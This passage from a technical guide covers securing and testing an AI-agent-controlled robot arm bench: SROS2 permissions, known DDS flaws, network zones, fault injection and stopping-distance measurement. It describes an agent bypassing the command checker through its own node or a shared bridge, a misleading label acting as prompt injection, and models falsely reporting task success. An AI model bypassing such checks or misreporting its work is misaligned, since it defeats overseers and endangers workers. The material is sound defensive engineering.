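Burns are the difficult case at the bench, because the checker's rule may be the only technical measure against them. If the designer relies on that rule to make the risk acceptable, it becomes a safety function and needs a Performance Level that an ordinary computer cannot provide. The temperature sensor and gate connected to the safety controller can perform this function instead. Speed and workspace limits also belong in the safety controller, even if the checker enforces them too. TNW suggests that an MHS file limiting an arm's speed and angles may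 perform a safety function under the EU's new machinery rules. That depends largely on whether the manufacturer relies on the file for protection or only uses it to keep the agent within limits that certified hardware already enforces.

Designers can test whether protection against injury depends on the checker by repeating the risk assessment as if the checker accepted every command. If a risk of injury is then no longer acceptable, it does, and the bench needs another guard, sensor or change in layout.

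## Securing the ROS 2 network

The command checker at the bench can reject only the commands that reach it. ROS 2 programs discover each other automatically, and by default they need no password or key to join the network. A program on a laptop plugged into a free network port can publish to the arm's joint topic, and the robot controller will act on those messages just as it acts on the checker's. Dividing a ROS 2 network into numbered domains only prevents separate projects from mixing by accident, since any program can use any domain number.

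Even without an intruder, an agent that writes programs could bypass the checker. It could start its own ROS 2 node and publish to the joint topic simply because that was the quickest way it found to move the arm.

Some networks are also open to the internet. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites a count by the security company Alias Robotics, which found more than 643 publicly reachable DDS services in 34 countries. Other industries use DDS too, so the count doesn't show how many belong to robots.

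### What DDS security adds

The DDS security standard defines five plug-ins, and ROS 2 uses three of them: authentication, access control and cryptography. Fazzari (2019), in *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*, explains that the other two, logging and data tagging, are optional, so not every DDS product supports them. An integrator who wants a record of rejected connections may therefore need a separate tool.

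Authentication establishes which program is communicating. Each program has a private key, which it never sends, and a certificate that links the matching public key to a name. A certificate authority, another key pair that the owner controls, signs the certificates. Programs that trust the same authority accept each other's names.

Access control uses a signed file that lists the topics a program may read or write. The cryptography plug-in encrypts each message and adds a tag that lets the receiver check whether anyone has changed the message.

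### Setting up SROS2

SROS2 is the set of ROS 2 tools for creating the keys, certificates and permission files. The owner first creates a keystore, the folder that holds these files, and SROS2 generates the certificate authority at the same time. According to ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore*, anyone with the authority's private key can change permissions and add new programs to the network. The robot doesn't need this key to run, so the owner should keep it offline, with a backup. If the key stayed on the agent's computer, a program written by the agent could use it to grant itself any permission.

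Next, the owner creates an enclave, a named identity with its own key, for each program that needs different permissions. Programs that share an enclave share its permissions. At the bench, the agent and the checker need separate enclaves. These are preferably on separate computers, because a program that can read another enclave's key file can use that identity.

The governance file sets the whole domain's rules for how to treat programs without a valid identity, whether to encrypt information about topics, and which topics need access control. SROS2 generates a version that encrypts all traffic. The owner should check that it also rejects programs without an identity.

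Each enclave also has its own permissions file. When SROS2 creates an enclave, this file allows access to every topic, so an owner who stops there has encryption but no useful access control. The owner has to write a policy and generate new permissions from it. SROS2 can draft a policy by recording what a running system does. This saves typing, but if the agent publishes to the joint topic during the recording, the draft will allow it. The draft may also leave out rare actions, such as clearing a fault. Someone who knows the cell should therefore read every line before signing.

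The certificate authority's signature protects both files. If someone adds even a blank line to a signed permissions file, the program that uses it won't start when security is enabled and enforced.

Security stays off until the owner sets the environment variable ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE to "true". Even then, according to the ROS 2 documentation, a program with missing or faulty security files still starts, but without security. To prevent this, the owner also has to set ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY to "Enforce". Both values are case-sensitive, so "True" leaves security off and "enforce" still lets unsecured programs start.

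Such a mistake may go unnoticed if it affects every program. If only the checker starts without security, it can't communicate with the secured programs, and somebody will soon find out why the arm isn't moving. But if every program uses the same startup script with a wrong keystore path, they all start unsecured and the arm works as usual. The integrator should therefore connect a laptop without keys and confirm that it can neither read the joint positions nor send a command. According to ROS 2's *Setting up security*, secure communication between different vendors' DDS products is not supported, so all the programs should use the same product.

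### Renewing and revoking keys

By default, the certificate authority is valid for ten years, while a robot arm may stay in service for fifteen. If nobody renews the certificates in time, the programs may refuse to connect after a routine restart. The owner should enter the expiry dates in the maintenance schedule and replace the files while the arm is out of use.

A stolen key is harder to deal with. The ROS 2 documentation tells owners to revoke it and create a new identity, but there is no quick way to do so. According to *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025), the owner can either wait for the enclave to expire, on a date fixed when it was created, or replace the security files on every device and restart all the nodes.

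The replacement might take an hour for one bench with six enclaves, but it takes much longer for 200 robots that share a certificate authority. Giving each cell its own authority limits the work and makes a key stolen from one cell useless in another. Shorter validity periods reduce the harm from an unnoticed theft but require more frequent renewals.

### Network permissions for the bench

The agent may read the state of the bench and send goals to the command checker. Only the checker may reach the motion controller, the ROS 2 node that passes planned paths to the robot controller. The motion planner therefore returns its path to the checker instead of sending it to the robot.

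| Enclave | May receive | May send |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Joint positions, camera images, the checker's replies | Goals to the checker |
| Command checker | The agent's goals, joint positions, images, object positions, planned paths | Requests to the planner, approved paths to the motion controller, replies to the agent |
| Motion planner | The checker's requests, joint positions | Planned paths to the checker |
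| Camera and vision software | Nothing | Images and object positions |
| Motion controller | Approved paths from the checker | Joint positions |
| Operator's display | Joint positions, images, the checker's replies | Nothing |

The policy must cover every route to the motion controller. Many ROS 2 nodes have a service for changing their settings, and the agent could use the planner's service to raise the planning speed. If the policy doesn't list that service for the agent, SROS2 blocks the request.

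Only one enclave should have permission to send motion commands. Xia and colleagues point out that a subscriber can't identify which of several permitted programs published a message. If a joystick program could also publish to the joint topic, the motion controller couldn't distinguish its commands from the checker's. It would be worse if the joystick program also subscribed to an open topic, because it could then pass on commands from programs with no permission to move the arm. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, therefore calls topic-level access control necessary but not sufficient, and argues that designers must also control how information flows between programs.

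The permissions also apply only to names, not to the content of messages. The agent is allowed to send goals to the checker, and SROS2 will deliver a goal of either 50 mm/s or 5,000 mm/s, so the checker's own rules have to reject the 5,000 mm/s goal.

### What a bridge does to the permissions

The table works only if the agent's program uses the agent's enclave. Many agents instead connect through rosbridge, which is a ROS 2 node with its own identity. SROS2 applies the bridge's permissions to every message the bridge passes on, and can't distinguish the agent's messages from those sent by a web page or a technician's tablet.

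Suppose the integrator gives rosbridge access to the motion controller so that a technician can move the arm during maintenance. When the agent connects to the same bridge, it gets that access too and can bypass the checker. All messages on the ROS 2 network are still encrypted and correctly signed, but the agent's are signed with the bridge's key.

The simplest remedy is to run a separate bridge for the agent, with only the permissions in the agent's row. The bridge should accept connections only from the agent's computer, and that connection needs its own login and encryption because SROS2 doesn't cover it. Maintenance tools can use a second bridge that the technician starts only when needed.

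Alternatively, the bridge can identify its users. OSRF, the foundation behind ROS, describes a robot fleet dashboard that checks each user's password and grants access to the secured network based on their role. An agent would need its own role and a password that doesn't give access to any other role.

Bridges to ROS 1, the older generation of the software, are riskier because ROS 1 has no comparable security. In one test, Xia and colleagues used SROS2 to deny a program access to a camera's topics, but the program still obtained images and changed a camera setting through the ROS 1 side of the bridge. Official support for ROS 1 ended in 2025, so integrators should replace ROS 1 programs where possible. Any that remain belong on a separate network, with a bridge that carries only the data they need.

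### Valid signatures on dangerous commands

A valid signature shows whose key signed a command but doesn't show that the command is safe. Suppose a label on a hot part reads "urgent, put straight into tray A". The camera driver signs the image, and the agent follows the text and signs a goal. SROS2 correctly delivers both, since each program used its own key within its permissions.

*RIPA* (2026) tested this kind of manipulation on ROS 2 robots controlled by language models, entirely in simulation. One attack sent false lidar data over the network. SROS2 blocks this attack because an outsider without a key can't publish the data. But it can't block a misleading label placed in front of a real camera, because the authorised driver signs whatever the camera records.

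Malicious software on the robot's own computer can also get past the signatures. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), such software changed commands before SROS2 encrypted them, so the false commands travelled over the network as legitimate traffic. It also sent data from a simulated robot doing the intended task to the monitoring software. A command checker that got all its information through ROS 2 could miss the attack, but the light curtain at the bench would still stop the arm.

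In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid that Siemens later used in its test cell. Their Bluetooth setup function used the same encryption keys on every robot and didn't properly check the data it received, so someone within radio range could gain full control of the onboard computer. Unitree said at the time that it had completed most of the fixes. SROS2 would not have prevented such a takeover, because Bluetooth setup doesn't use ROS 2. A buyer should switch off unneeded radio interfaces and install the maker's updates before connecting the robot to a cell.

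### Encryption and safety protocols

The Siemens humanoid receives its stop command through PROFIsafe. Both PROFIsafe and DDS security let a receiver detect altered messages, but they protect against different problems.

| Event | DDS security | PROFIsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical noise changes a message | The receiver discards it | The checksum reveals the error, and the receiver goes to its safe state |
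| An attacker changes a message | The receiver discards it | The attacker may be able to calculate a matching checksum |
| An outsider reads a message | The content is unreadable | The content is readable |
| A message is missing or late | The receiver may simply continue | The watchdog timer expires, and the receiver goes to its safe state |
| Messages arrive in the wrong order | The response depends on the DDS settings | The sequence number reveals the error |

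PROFIsafe's checksum uses no secret key because its designers were concerned with noise and faulty equipment. They had to calculate how often an error could go undetected. Safety protocols usually have to keep this rate at or below 1% of the permitted PFH, and for SIL 3 that 1% is 10⁻⁹ per hour. DDS security has no calculated rate of this kind. A network that carries safety messages and is open to attackers therefore needs both kinds of protection.

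Hartmann and colleagues report that a new clause in ISO 10218-1:2025 requires communication for safety functions to be protected against corrupted, delayed and masked messages. A masked message is one the receiver mistakes for a genuine safety message. The clause sorts networks into three categories from IEC 62280, a railway standard. Category 1 is a closed network with known participants, and category 3 is one where designers can't rule out unauthorised access. A network that includes an agent's computer with an internet connection is closer to category 3.

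### Why a stop signal should not be a ROS 2 topic

Suppose a camera program publishes "stop" on a topic when it detects a hand. If the message doesn't arrive, the motion controller receives nothing, just as it does when there is no hand, and the arm keeps moving.

*Vulnerability Analysis of Cross-Layer Attacks on ROS 2*, by Ryu, Lee and Park, showed that an attacker on the same network could block messages even with SROS2 encryption on, though not change them. The ROS 2 nodes continued as if the connection were working. The attacker could also find the nodes without a key, because ROS 2 programs announce their network addresses unencrypted.

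A better design reverses the signal. The camera program publishes "clear" 20 times a second, and the motion controller brakes if it receives no message for 100 ms. The arm therefore stops if the messages are blocked, the cable breaks or the program crashes. This is a useful addition, but the camera program and the motion controller still run on ordinary computers without a PFH. If the camera program keeps publishing "clear" after its image has frozen, the arm keeps moving.

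The bench avoids the problem by using a wired stop signal. If another cell has to send the signal over a network, the designer should use a safety protocol between certified devices and account for the protocol's time limit in the separation distance. With the 192 ms limit from the Siemens cell, the light curtain would have to be 1,600 mm/s × 0.192 s ≈ 307 mm further away.

### Known flaws up to 2025

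In 2021, researchers reported 13 vulnerabilities, 12 of them in six DDS products and one in the DDS standard. *Security vulnerabilities on the Data Distribution Service (DDS)* (Cabral Berenfus, 2021) describes some that allowed malformed messages to flood a computer with traffic and others that came from errors in how the software read configuration files. Most vendors released patches or other remedies.

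A year later, Deng, Xu and colleagues looked for design errors in SROS2 in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*. They reduced ROS 2, which has more than 500,000 lines of code, to a model of how its nodes communicate, then used a program to search the model for states that broke a security rule. The search found four vulnerabilities, which the researchers confirmed on simulated and real robots. Some allowed a robot to send or read messages without permission. The ROS 2 maintainers acknowledged the findings and added temporary mitigations.

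CVE-2023-24010, made public in January 2025, matters more for the bench. Some DDS products do not properly check the signature on permissions documents, so an attacker who already has a valid certificate can obtain rights that the owner never granted. The agent at the bench has a valid certificate, and the permissions table relies on this signature check.

Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-24010* (2025) lists the flaw under Fast DDS, the default DDS product in ROS 2, and gives its severity as 8.2 out of 10. CVELogic's *CVE-2023-24011* (2025) describes the same flaw in Cyclone DDS, and GCVE's *CVE-2023-24012* (2025) describes it in OpenDDS, so switching to either product doesn't avoid it. OSV's *CVE-2023-24010* (2025) lists no fixed version. Ubuntu still marks the Fast DDS package in its 26.04 release as "Needs evaluation", meaning nobody has confirmed whether it is affected.

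In the same year, Xia and colleagues also found that SROS2 doesn't tie an enclave firmly to one program, so a program can start another that uses any enclave whose files it can read. Of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they examined, 45 used packages from outside developers, so owners often run code they didn't write. The ROS 2 team acknowledged the report. The researchers recommend tying enclaves to particular nodes, restricting access to internal functions and inspecting packages before installation. Their inspection tool found 92.6% of the 539 topics they had identified by hand. Owners can already keep each key file in a separate user account or on a separate computer, which matters most when an agent writes its own programs.

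### Which ROS 2 releases have fixes for the 2026 flaws

Researchers reported many more flaws in Fast DDS in 2026. Cybersecurity Help's April bulletin, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Fast DDS* (2026), lists nine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62599* (2026) describes one that lets an attacker crash Fast DDS remotely, but only when security is on. Owners should still keep SROS2 on, because without it any program could send commands to the arm.

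Two more flaws became public on 9 September. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22590* (2026) describes one that can reveal parts of a program's memory, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-22591* (2026) describes one that lets an attacker crash a program remotely. If the checker crashed, production at the bench would stop, but the safety controller would keep working.

The table shows the lowest Fast DDS version that fixes all three flaws in each supported ROS 2 release.

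| ROS 2 release | Fast DDS series | Lowest version with all three fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Humble | 2.6 | 2.6.12 |
| Jazzy | 2.14 | 2.14.6 |
| Kilted | 3.2 | 3.2.4 |
| Lyrical | 3.6 | Any 3.6 version |

Debian's *CVE-2026-45094* lists a fix for a fourth flaw only in Fast DDS 3.6.2, and lists Debian's packages, from version 2.1 to 3.3, as vulnerable. Therefore, of the four releases, only Lyrical has a listed fix for all four 2026 flaws, provided that the owner has installed Fast DDS 3.6.2 or later. Lyrical's initial Fast DDS version may be older, since ROS 2's *Supported platforms* gives only "3.6.x". No release has a listed fix for the faulty signature check, CVE-2023-24010.

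Choosing a supported release is therefore not enough. Ryu and colleagues used Humble with Fast DDS 2.6.9, which lacks all these fixes, and an older installation may run the same version. Owners should check the Fast DDS version on every computer, including the one inside the robot. Lyrical is the better choice for a new cell, and according to Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*, it will be supported until May 2031.

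### Zenoh as an alternative

ROS 2 can also run on Zenoh, a newer protocol, instead of DDS. Open Robotics has fully supported Zenoh since the 2025 Kilted release, with authentication, access control and encryption. Fast DDS is still the default in Lyrical, according to ROS 2's *Release Lyrical Luth*.

According to Zenoh's *Security*, the protocol has no encryption or signatures of its own and relies on the underlying connection, such as TLS, to protect messages. TLS protects messages on their way to and from a Zenoh router, but the router itself handles them unencrypted, so someone who controls it could read or change them. With DDS security, the sending program encrypts the message and the receiving program decrypts it.

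Owners can keep their SROS2 policies, because a tool described in ROS Index's *zenoh_security_tools* converts the policies and keys into Zenoh settings. The router needs its own enclave. The tool can also generate access rules without keys, which is convenient for testing. Rules without keys would be too weak at the bench, because a program could claim to be the checker without proving it.

Switching to Zenoh avoids the flaws in Fast DDS, including the faulty signature check, but Zenoh may have undiscovered flaws. Zenoh is a reasonable choice for a new cell if the owner protects the router as carefully as they protect the checker.

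### What encryption costs

*Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026) reports that DDS security degrades fast control loops on small onboard computers because it adds computation and makes messages larger. The survey *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) lists studies of this overhead going back to 2018. The results depend on the processor, message size and software version, so an integrator has to measure the overhead on the actual system.

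Camera streams on small boards are the first place to check for delays from encryption. A camera that sends 30 uncompressed colour images a second at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels produces about 187 MB/s. If a desktop processor encrypts 1 GB/s, each image takes 6 ms, and encrypting the stream uses about a fifth of one core. A small board without encryption hardware might manage 60 MB/s. Each image would then take about 100 ms, but a new one arrives every 33 ms, so the board would fall behind.

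A target for six joints is 48 bytes, and encrypting the data takes about a microsecond even on the small board. Each message also has a fixed overhead, which adds up at 500 messages a second. The integrator should therefore measure the longest delay as well as the average while the cameras are running.

If encryption slows the images too much, the governance file can set their topic to be signed but not encrypted. This saves some computing and still lets the receiver detect any change, but outsiders can then see the images of the bench. Compressing the images before encrypting them usually saves more computing.

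### ISO 10218 and IEC 62443

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 did not mention cybersecurity. Hartmann and colleagues report that clause 5.1.16 of the 2025 edition requires robot makers to assess cyber threats. Makers who find that a threat could lead to a safety risk must secure the communication interfaces, authenticate users and use encrypted protocols. According to IDEC, a maker of safety components, Part 2 has a cybersecurity clause for integrators, 5.2.16.

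ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes these new requirements as applying only as far as cybersecurity affects the safety of industrial robots. The theft of camera images may therefore fall outside them, though laws such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may cover it. At the bench, the threat assessment has to consider unauthorised motion commands and changes to the speed limit. SROS2 is one possible measure against unauthorised commands, but it doesn't protect the safety controller's settings, which need the key switch and password.

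An ELE Times article by someone who helped revise ISO 10218 explains that, for security, the standard refers to IEC TS 63074, which in turn refers to the IEC 62443 series. The author would have liked more emphasis on IEC 62443.

IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and conduits (the controlled connections between them). It grades each zone's protection by security level, from 1 to 4, according to the skill and resources of the attacker the zone should withstand. Unlike a SIL, a security level has no failure rate, because attackers choose when to act and can repeat an attack that works.

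| Zone at the bench | Equipment | Permitted connections |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's computer, with internet access to the model | Goals to the checker; replies, joint positions and images back |
| Control | Checker, planner, cameras, motion controller and robot controller | The agent's goals in; status signals from the safety controller |
| Safety | Light curtain, safety controller and stop circuits | Wired stop signal to the robot; status signals out |

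The agent's computer shouldn't join the DDS network. The checker's computer can have two network cards, one for each zone, and run the agent's restricted bridge between them without forwarding any other traffic. The agent then can't send DDS messages directly to the motion controller, so it has no direct way to exploit the faulty signature check or the other flaws in Fast DDS. Security now depends more on the bridge and the checker's computer, so the owner must update them promptly.

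A technician's laptop can easily link the two zones without anyone noticing if it connects to the control network by cable and to the office network by Wi-Fi. The owner can provide a dedicated laptop with its radios off, disable unused network sockets, and keep the robot maker's remote-access connection unplugged except during a service visit.

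## Testing with the real controller and injected faults

The designer placed the bench's light curtain 706 mm from the gripper, assuming that the arm brakes in 300 ms. That braking time has not yet been tested, nor have the checker's rules, the network permissions and the reset logic. Tests have to show whether they work together, including when something fails. Starting with the real arm would be slow and could hurt someone, so engineers usually begin with the simplest simulation and replace its parts with real ones step by step.

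### The ladder of tests

| Test | What is real | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Agent, prompt and tool list | Wrong tools, units or order of work | All movement |
| Software in simulation | Also the checker and the ROS 2 programs | Collisions, failed plans, lost messages | Wiring and the controllers' real timing |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Also the robot controller, safety controller and stop wiring | Late reactions, wiring faults, errors in the reset logic | Real braking, friction and contact |
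| Real arm at reduced speed | The whole bench | Slipping parts, calibration errors, poor images | The full stopping distance |
| Real arm at full speed | The whole bench in normal use | Stopping time and distance, vibration | Rare events |

*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) measured how much results change when a simulated robot replaces a text description. The agent chooses from prewritten skills for a mobile robot. Four agent designs each attempted 39 household tasks three times. In the text version, a program reported the result of each action, while in the simulator the robot had to move and interpret camera images.

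Of the 293 runs that succeeded in text, only 168 (57.3%) succeeded in the simulator. Of the 175 that failed in text, 20 succeeded in the simulator. A failure in text is therefore a good reason to reject a design early, but a success is only weak evidence that it will work in the simulator. Text tests are still worth running because the researchers completed 950 of them an hour, compared with 87 in the simulator.

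The tester first runs the real arm at no more than 250 mm/s, with everyone out of reach. Braking distance at a quarter of full speed is about a sixteenth as long, so slow tests are a poor guide to stopping at full speed. Once the stop functions have passed at low speed, the tester repeats the tests at full speed, using a dummy hand until the measured stopping distance has confirmed the curtain's position.

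### A hardware-in-the-loop bench for the arm

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real controller to a simulated machine. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) describes such a bench for cars, with a real control unit, the vehicle's data bus and a physical steering wheel and pedals. For the arm, the division could look like this:

| Part | Real or simulated | Typical cycle |
|---|---|---|
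| Agent and its computer | Real | 1 to 10 s per reply |
| Command checker and ROS 2 programs | Real | Milliseconds; planning takes up to several seconds |
| Robot controller | Real | 4 ms |
| Safety controller | Real | 40 ms |
| Reset, start and emergency-stop buttons | Real | None |
| Drives, motors and arm | Simulated | 1 ms |
| Hand, parts and holder | Simulated | 1 ms |
| Camera | Simulated images | 33 ms |
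| Light curtain | Two relays that the simulator operates | Switches within a few milliseconds |

The simulator reads the joint targets from the robot controller and returns the positions that the arm's sensors would report. It has to finish each step within 1 ms. If it falls behind, the controller receives old positions and may report a fault that the real arm would never cause, so the tester should log late steps and discard any run that contains one. Some robot makers may offer no connection for a simulated arm. The integrator can then use the maker's software copy of the controller, but has to wait for the real arm to test the stop circuits.

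The light curtain has two output wires, and both carry 24 volts while the beams are clear. On the test bench, a relay replaces each output. The simulator opens both relays to imitate a hand breaking the beams, or opens one and keeps the other closed to imitate a stuck channel. The stop signal runs from the safety controller to the robot controller's protective-stop input over the same type of wires as in the finished cell, and the simulator only reads it. If the signal passed through the simulator or ROS 2, the test would cover a different route from the one that protects the person.

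The motors stay disconnected from the drives' power. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025), which puts a real flight controller into a simulated drone, also advises isolating the power supply to prevent unintended activation.

### Connecting the agent and recording its output

The agent connects through the same restricted bridge as in the cell, with the same permissions and prompt, because even one sentence of the prompt can change its behaviour. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, had language models fly drones in simulation and then in reality. When they replaced the prompt's statement that the aircraft was simulated with one saying it was real, Claude Haiku 4.5 added a health check before take-off that it had previously left out. This is a single observation,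 but it is a good reason not to tell the agent that it is being tested.

For each run, the tester records the model version and settings, the full prompt, the tool list, the images, the agent's raw replies, the checker's decisions, the joint positions and the state of the stop wires, all timestamped by one clock. A replay program can later send the recorded tool calls to the checker at their original times, without the model. Because the input is identical, a different result points to a change in the checker, the ROS 2 programs or the controllers, or to variation in their timing.

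A recorded agent can't react to anything new. If an updated checker rejects the third call, the recording continues with the fourth as if the part were already in the gripper, so the replay should stop at the first difference. Recordings are also useful because providers can withdraw models. This happened during the drone study, and the researchers had to test a preview version instead.

### The fault list

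In ROS 2, testers often inject faults with a small program between the sender and the receiver. They rename the sender's topic, and the program republishes each message on the original topic, unchanged or with an error. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) uses this method for a racing car. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) uses it to corrupt, delay or drop a robot's sensor messages and adds a script that kills nodes. *FaultGene* (2026), a study of automated driving, also flips individual bits in processor registers to imitate memory errors.

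On the bench, SROS2 would block a fault-injection program because it has no permission to publish. The tester therefore needs a separate keystore for the tests and must remove it afterwards. Otherwise, a program with permission to alter motion commands would remain on the network.

Before injecting faults, the tester records a fault-free run as a reference. The numbers in the pass criteria below are examples for the bench.

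| Fault | How to inject it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent silent or late | Pause the agent's program for 60 s during a task, then resume it | The arm starts no new movement; the checker rejects a command based on an old image |
| Flood of commands | Replay 1,000 valid goals a second | The checker accepts one goal at a time and keeps responding |
| Wrong units | Multiply speeds by 1,000; send angles in degrees | The checker rejects every command, and no joint moves |
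| Stale camera image | Repeat one image, once with its old time and once with a new time | The checker rejects commands based on either |
| Lost network | Unplug the checker's cable while it is sending speed commands | Braking begins within 100 ms; the arm stays still when the cable is back |
| Expired certificate | Give the checker a certificate valid for ten minutes, then restart it after expiry | The checker cannot join the network, and the display shows why |
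| One safety channel stuck | Keep one curtain relay closed while the other opens; repeat with the relays swapped | The arm stops; the safety controller reports the fault and refuses a reset |
| Emergency stop during motion | Press the real button at random moments at full speed | The arm stops within the specified time; releasing the button starts nothing |
| Power loss | Switch off each computer and controller in turn, then the whole cell | The arm reaches standstill, the gripper holds its part, and nothing moves when power returns |

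The hardware-in-the-loop bench can't show whether the brakes hold or the gripper keeps its grip, so the tester repeats the last two tests on the real arm.

During each fault in the agent, computer or network, the tester should also open both curtain relays. The stop signal must arrive as quickly as in the reference run. If a flood of commands delays it, the safety route shares something with the command route, perhaps a processor or a network switch, and the designer's claim that the agent cannot affect the safety function is false.

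A stale image sent again with a new timestamp passes any check of its age. The vision software can detect the repeat by comparing its pixels with those of the previous image, because noise makes two real photographs differ slightly even when nothing has moved. Simulated images often have no noise, so the simulator must add some, or the vision software will report a frozen camera whenever the scene is still.

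The pass criterion for a silent agent depends on the machine. Ramos Silva and Burke killed the program that had started a simulated drone's survey. The drone reached four more points on its planned route during about four minutes with nothing connected, and it later landed as intended. That was a pass, because a survey drone should not stop in mid-air when a connection fails. The bench arm may finish a movement the checker has approved but must not begin another.

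Testers also need to inject each fault several times at different moments, because a cable failure may have no effect during planning but be dangerous during a movement. Huang and colleagues injected faults into their real two-channel hardware, but they report one detection time per fault and don't say how many times they repeated each test, so the longest possible delay is unknown.

### Measuring stopping time and distance

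The stopping time runs from the moment an object breaks the beam until the arm stands still. The hardware-in-the-loop bench can measure the electronic delays, apart from the curtain's own. The braking time there is only a number that somebody typed into the simulator, so the tester has to measure it on the real arm:

1. Put the heaviest permitted part in the gripper and program a full-speed movement with the arm fully extended.
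2. Use a small actuator to push a 30 mm test rod through the light curtain at random moments.
3. Record the rod, the curtain's outputs, the stop signal and the arm's movement on one clock.
4. Note the time and distance to standstill, and repeat ten times for each combination of load, speed and pose.

The shared clock matters because a 50 ms difference between two clocks would put the curtain 80 mm out of place. Ding and colleagues plan to align their controller logs with high-speed video of the robot. A simpler method is to put a lamp in the camera's view that lights when the rod enters the beam. At 240 frames per second, the uncertainty is about 4 ms, or 4 mm for an arm moving at 1 m/s.

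The tester has to watch the arm itself, because a software log records only when a program ordered the stop. When Hübel and colleagues interrupted a walking four-legged robot nine times, the commanded speed reached zero after a median of 19 ms, but the robot then still had to brake.

Triggering stops at random moments matters because the safety controller reads its inputs in cycles. With a 40 ms cycle, the response times of otherwise identical stops can differ by up to 40 ms. The difference can be larger in systems with longer cycles. The robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recalculates its protective distance every 100 ms, and a person can walk 160 mm in that time.

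Each kind of stop needs its own measurement because different triggers may produce different stop categories. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) left Category 0 stops out of its collision tests with a UR10e arm because only a limit violation or a detected fault could trigger them. Pressing the emergency-stop button on such an arm therefore doesn't test a Category 0 stop.

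The next table gives illustrative results for the bench, not measurements from a real product. Each row shows the longest of ten stops.

| Speed | Load | Pose and direction | Stopping time | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | None | Half extended, horizontal | 126 ms | 23 mm |
| 1 m/s | None | Half extended, horizontal | 306 ms | 181 mm |
| 1 m/s | 2 kg | Half extended, horizontal | 342 ms | 200 mm |
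| 1 m/s | 2 kg | Fully extended, horizontal | 368 ms | 213 mm |
| 1 m/s | 2 kg | Fully extended, downwards | 398 ms | 228 mm |

The downward movement takes longest because the brakes also have to work against gravity. The designer had calculated 361 ms, which would have been sufficient for a half-extended arm but is too short for both fully extended cases. With the highest value, the separation distance is

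S = 1,600 × 0.398 + 128 ≈ 765 mm

The curtain therefore has to move 59 mm further away, before adding any tolerance. If the ten downward stops averaged 382 ms, a designer who used that average would place the curtain at 739 mm, about 26 mm too close for the slowest stop. The limit on the arm's workspace also needs a margin of 220 mm rather than 200 mm, because worst-case braking takes about 340 ms instead of 300 ms.

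Ding and colleagues label each figure in their timing calculation as taken from a data sheet, set in software or measured. An integrator can use the same labels to see which figures still depend on an assumption.

### Three published test campaigns

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, describes long simulations, repeated scenarios and real experiments as the usual methods for testing reliability, often with fault injection. Three test campaigns from 2026 show what each method contributes, but none connected a real robot controller to a simulated robot, so they provide little evidence about stop wiring or controller timing.

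*RoboVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) ran the ROS 2 navigation software of a TurtleBot 4 more than 100,000 times in simulation. It varied maps, routes, obstacles and software settings, added noise to the laser scanner's data and dropped up to 15% of that data. It ran each of the 5,480 configurations 20 times. A computing cluster simulated about 1,800 hours of robot operation in roughly seven hours.

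In the safety tests, 61% of runs passed. A run failed if the robot came closer to an obstacle than a calculated minimum distance, even if it didn't hit anything. Of the failed runs, 94% came from configurations that failed all 20 times, so most of these failures were systematic. In the tests that concentrated on noise and lost data, 83% of runs passed, and only about a third of the failures came from configurations that always failed. Running each configuration only once could not have distinguished systematic failures from intermittent ones. Failures clustered at corners, at doorways and near walls, which suggests that a test in an open room would have missed many of them.

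Hübel and colleagues injected faults into the text version of 161 tasks. Some faults produced a success report even though the robot had stopped short of its target. With a medium-sized model, two agent designs each completed 62.9% of tasks when no faults were injected, and 56.7% and 54.9% when they were. One pair of runs with a smaller model shows how this small gap can arise. When a route was blocked, one agent chose another viewpoint and finished the task, while the other kept retrying the blocked route and later ran out of steps.

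The agent then ran on a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, with an operator approving its movements, and completed 11 of 15 trials. In the interruption tests, the local software ordered the stop in 19 ms, while the model took 3.2 to 3.9 seconds to choose its next action. The tests included only nine interruptions, too few to establish a worst case.

Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,037 drone trials, all but 27 of them in simulation, and 123 failed. In 62 of the failures, the model reported success to the operator. In 30 of those 62, it was repeating a false success message from the researchers' server. The 62 also include 20 trials in which the model sent the next command as soon as the drone accepted the previous one, without checking that the drone had arrived.

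A bench test program should therefore judge success from the joint positions and the location of the part, and check an agent's message that "the part is in the tray" against them.

### How passed tests can mislead

Simulated contact depends on chosen values for friction and stiffness. A part may slide smoothly into the simulated holder but jam in the real one, and the simulation would never show the agent's repeated attempts to free it. The humanoid stop monitor was also sensitive to friction, recognising far fewer unsafe states when the simulated floor had more grip. The tester should vary the friction over a plausible range and compare some simulated runs with real ones.

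A simulated stop can also be too optimistic because it leaves out reaction time. Pasch and colleagues calculated a stopping distance of 5 cm using only the robot's top speed of 0.5 m/s and its configured deceleration. A 100 ms delay before braking would add another 5 cm.

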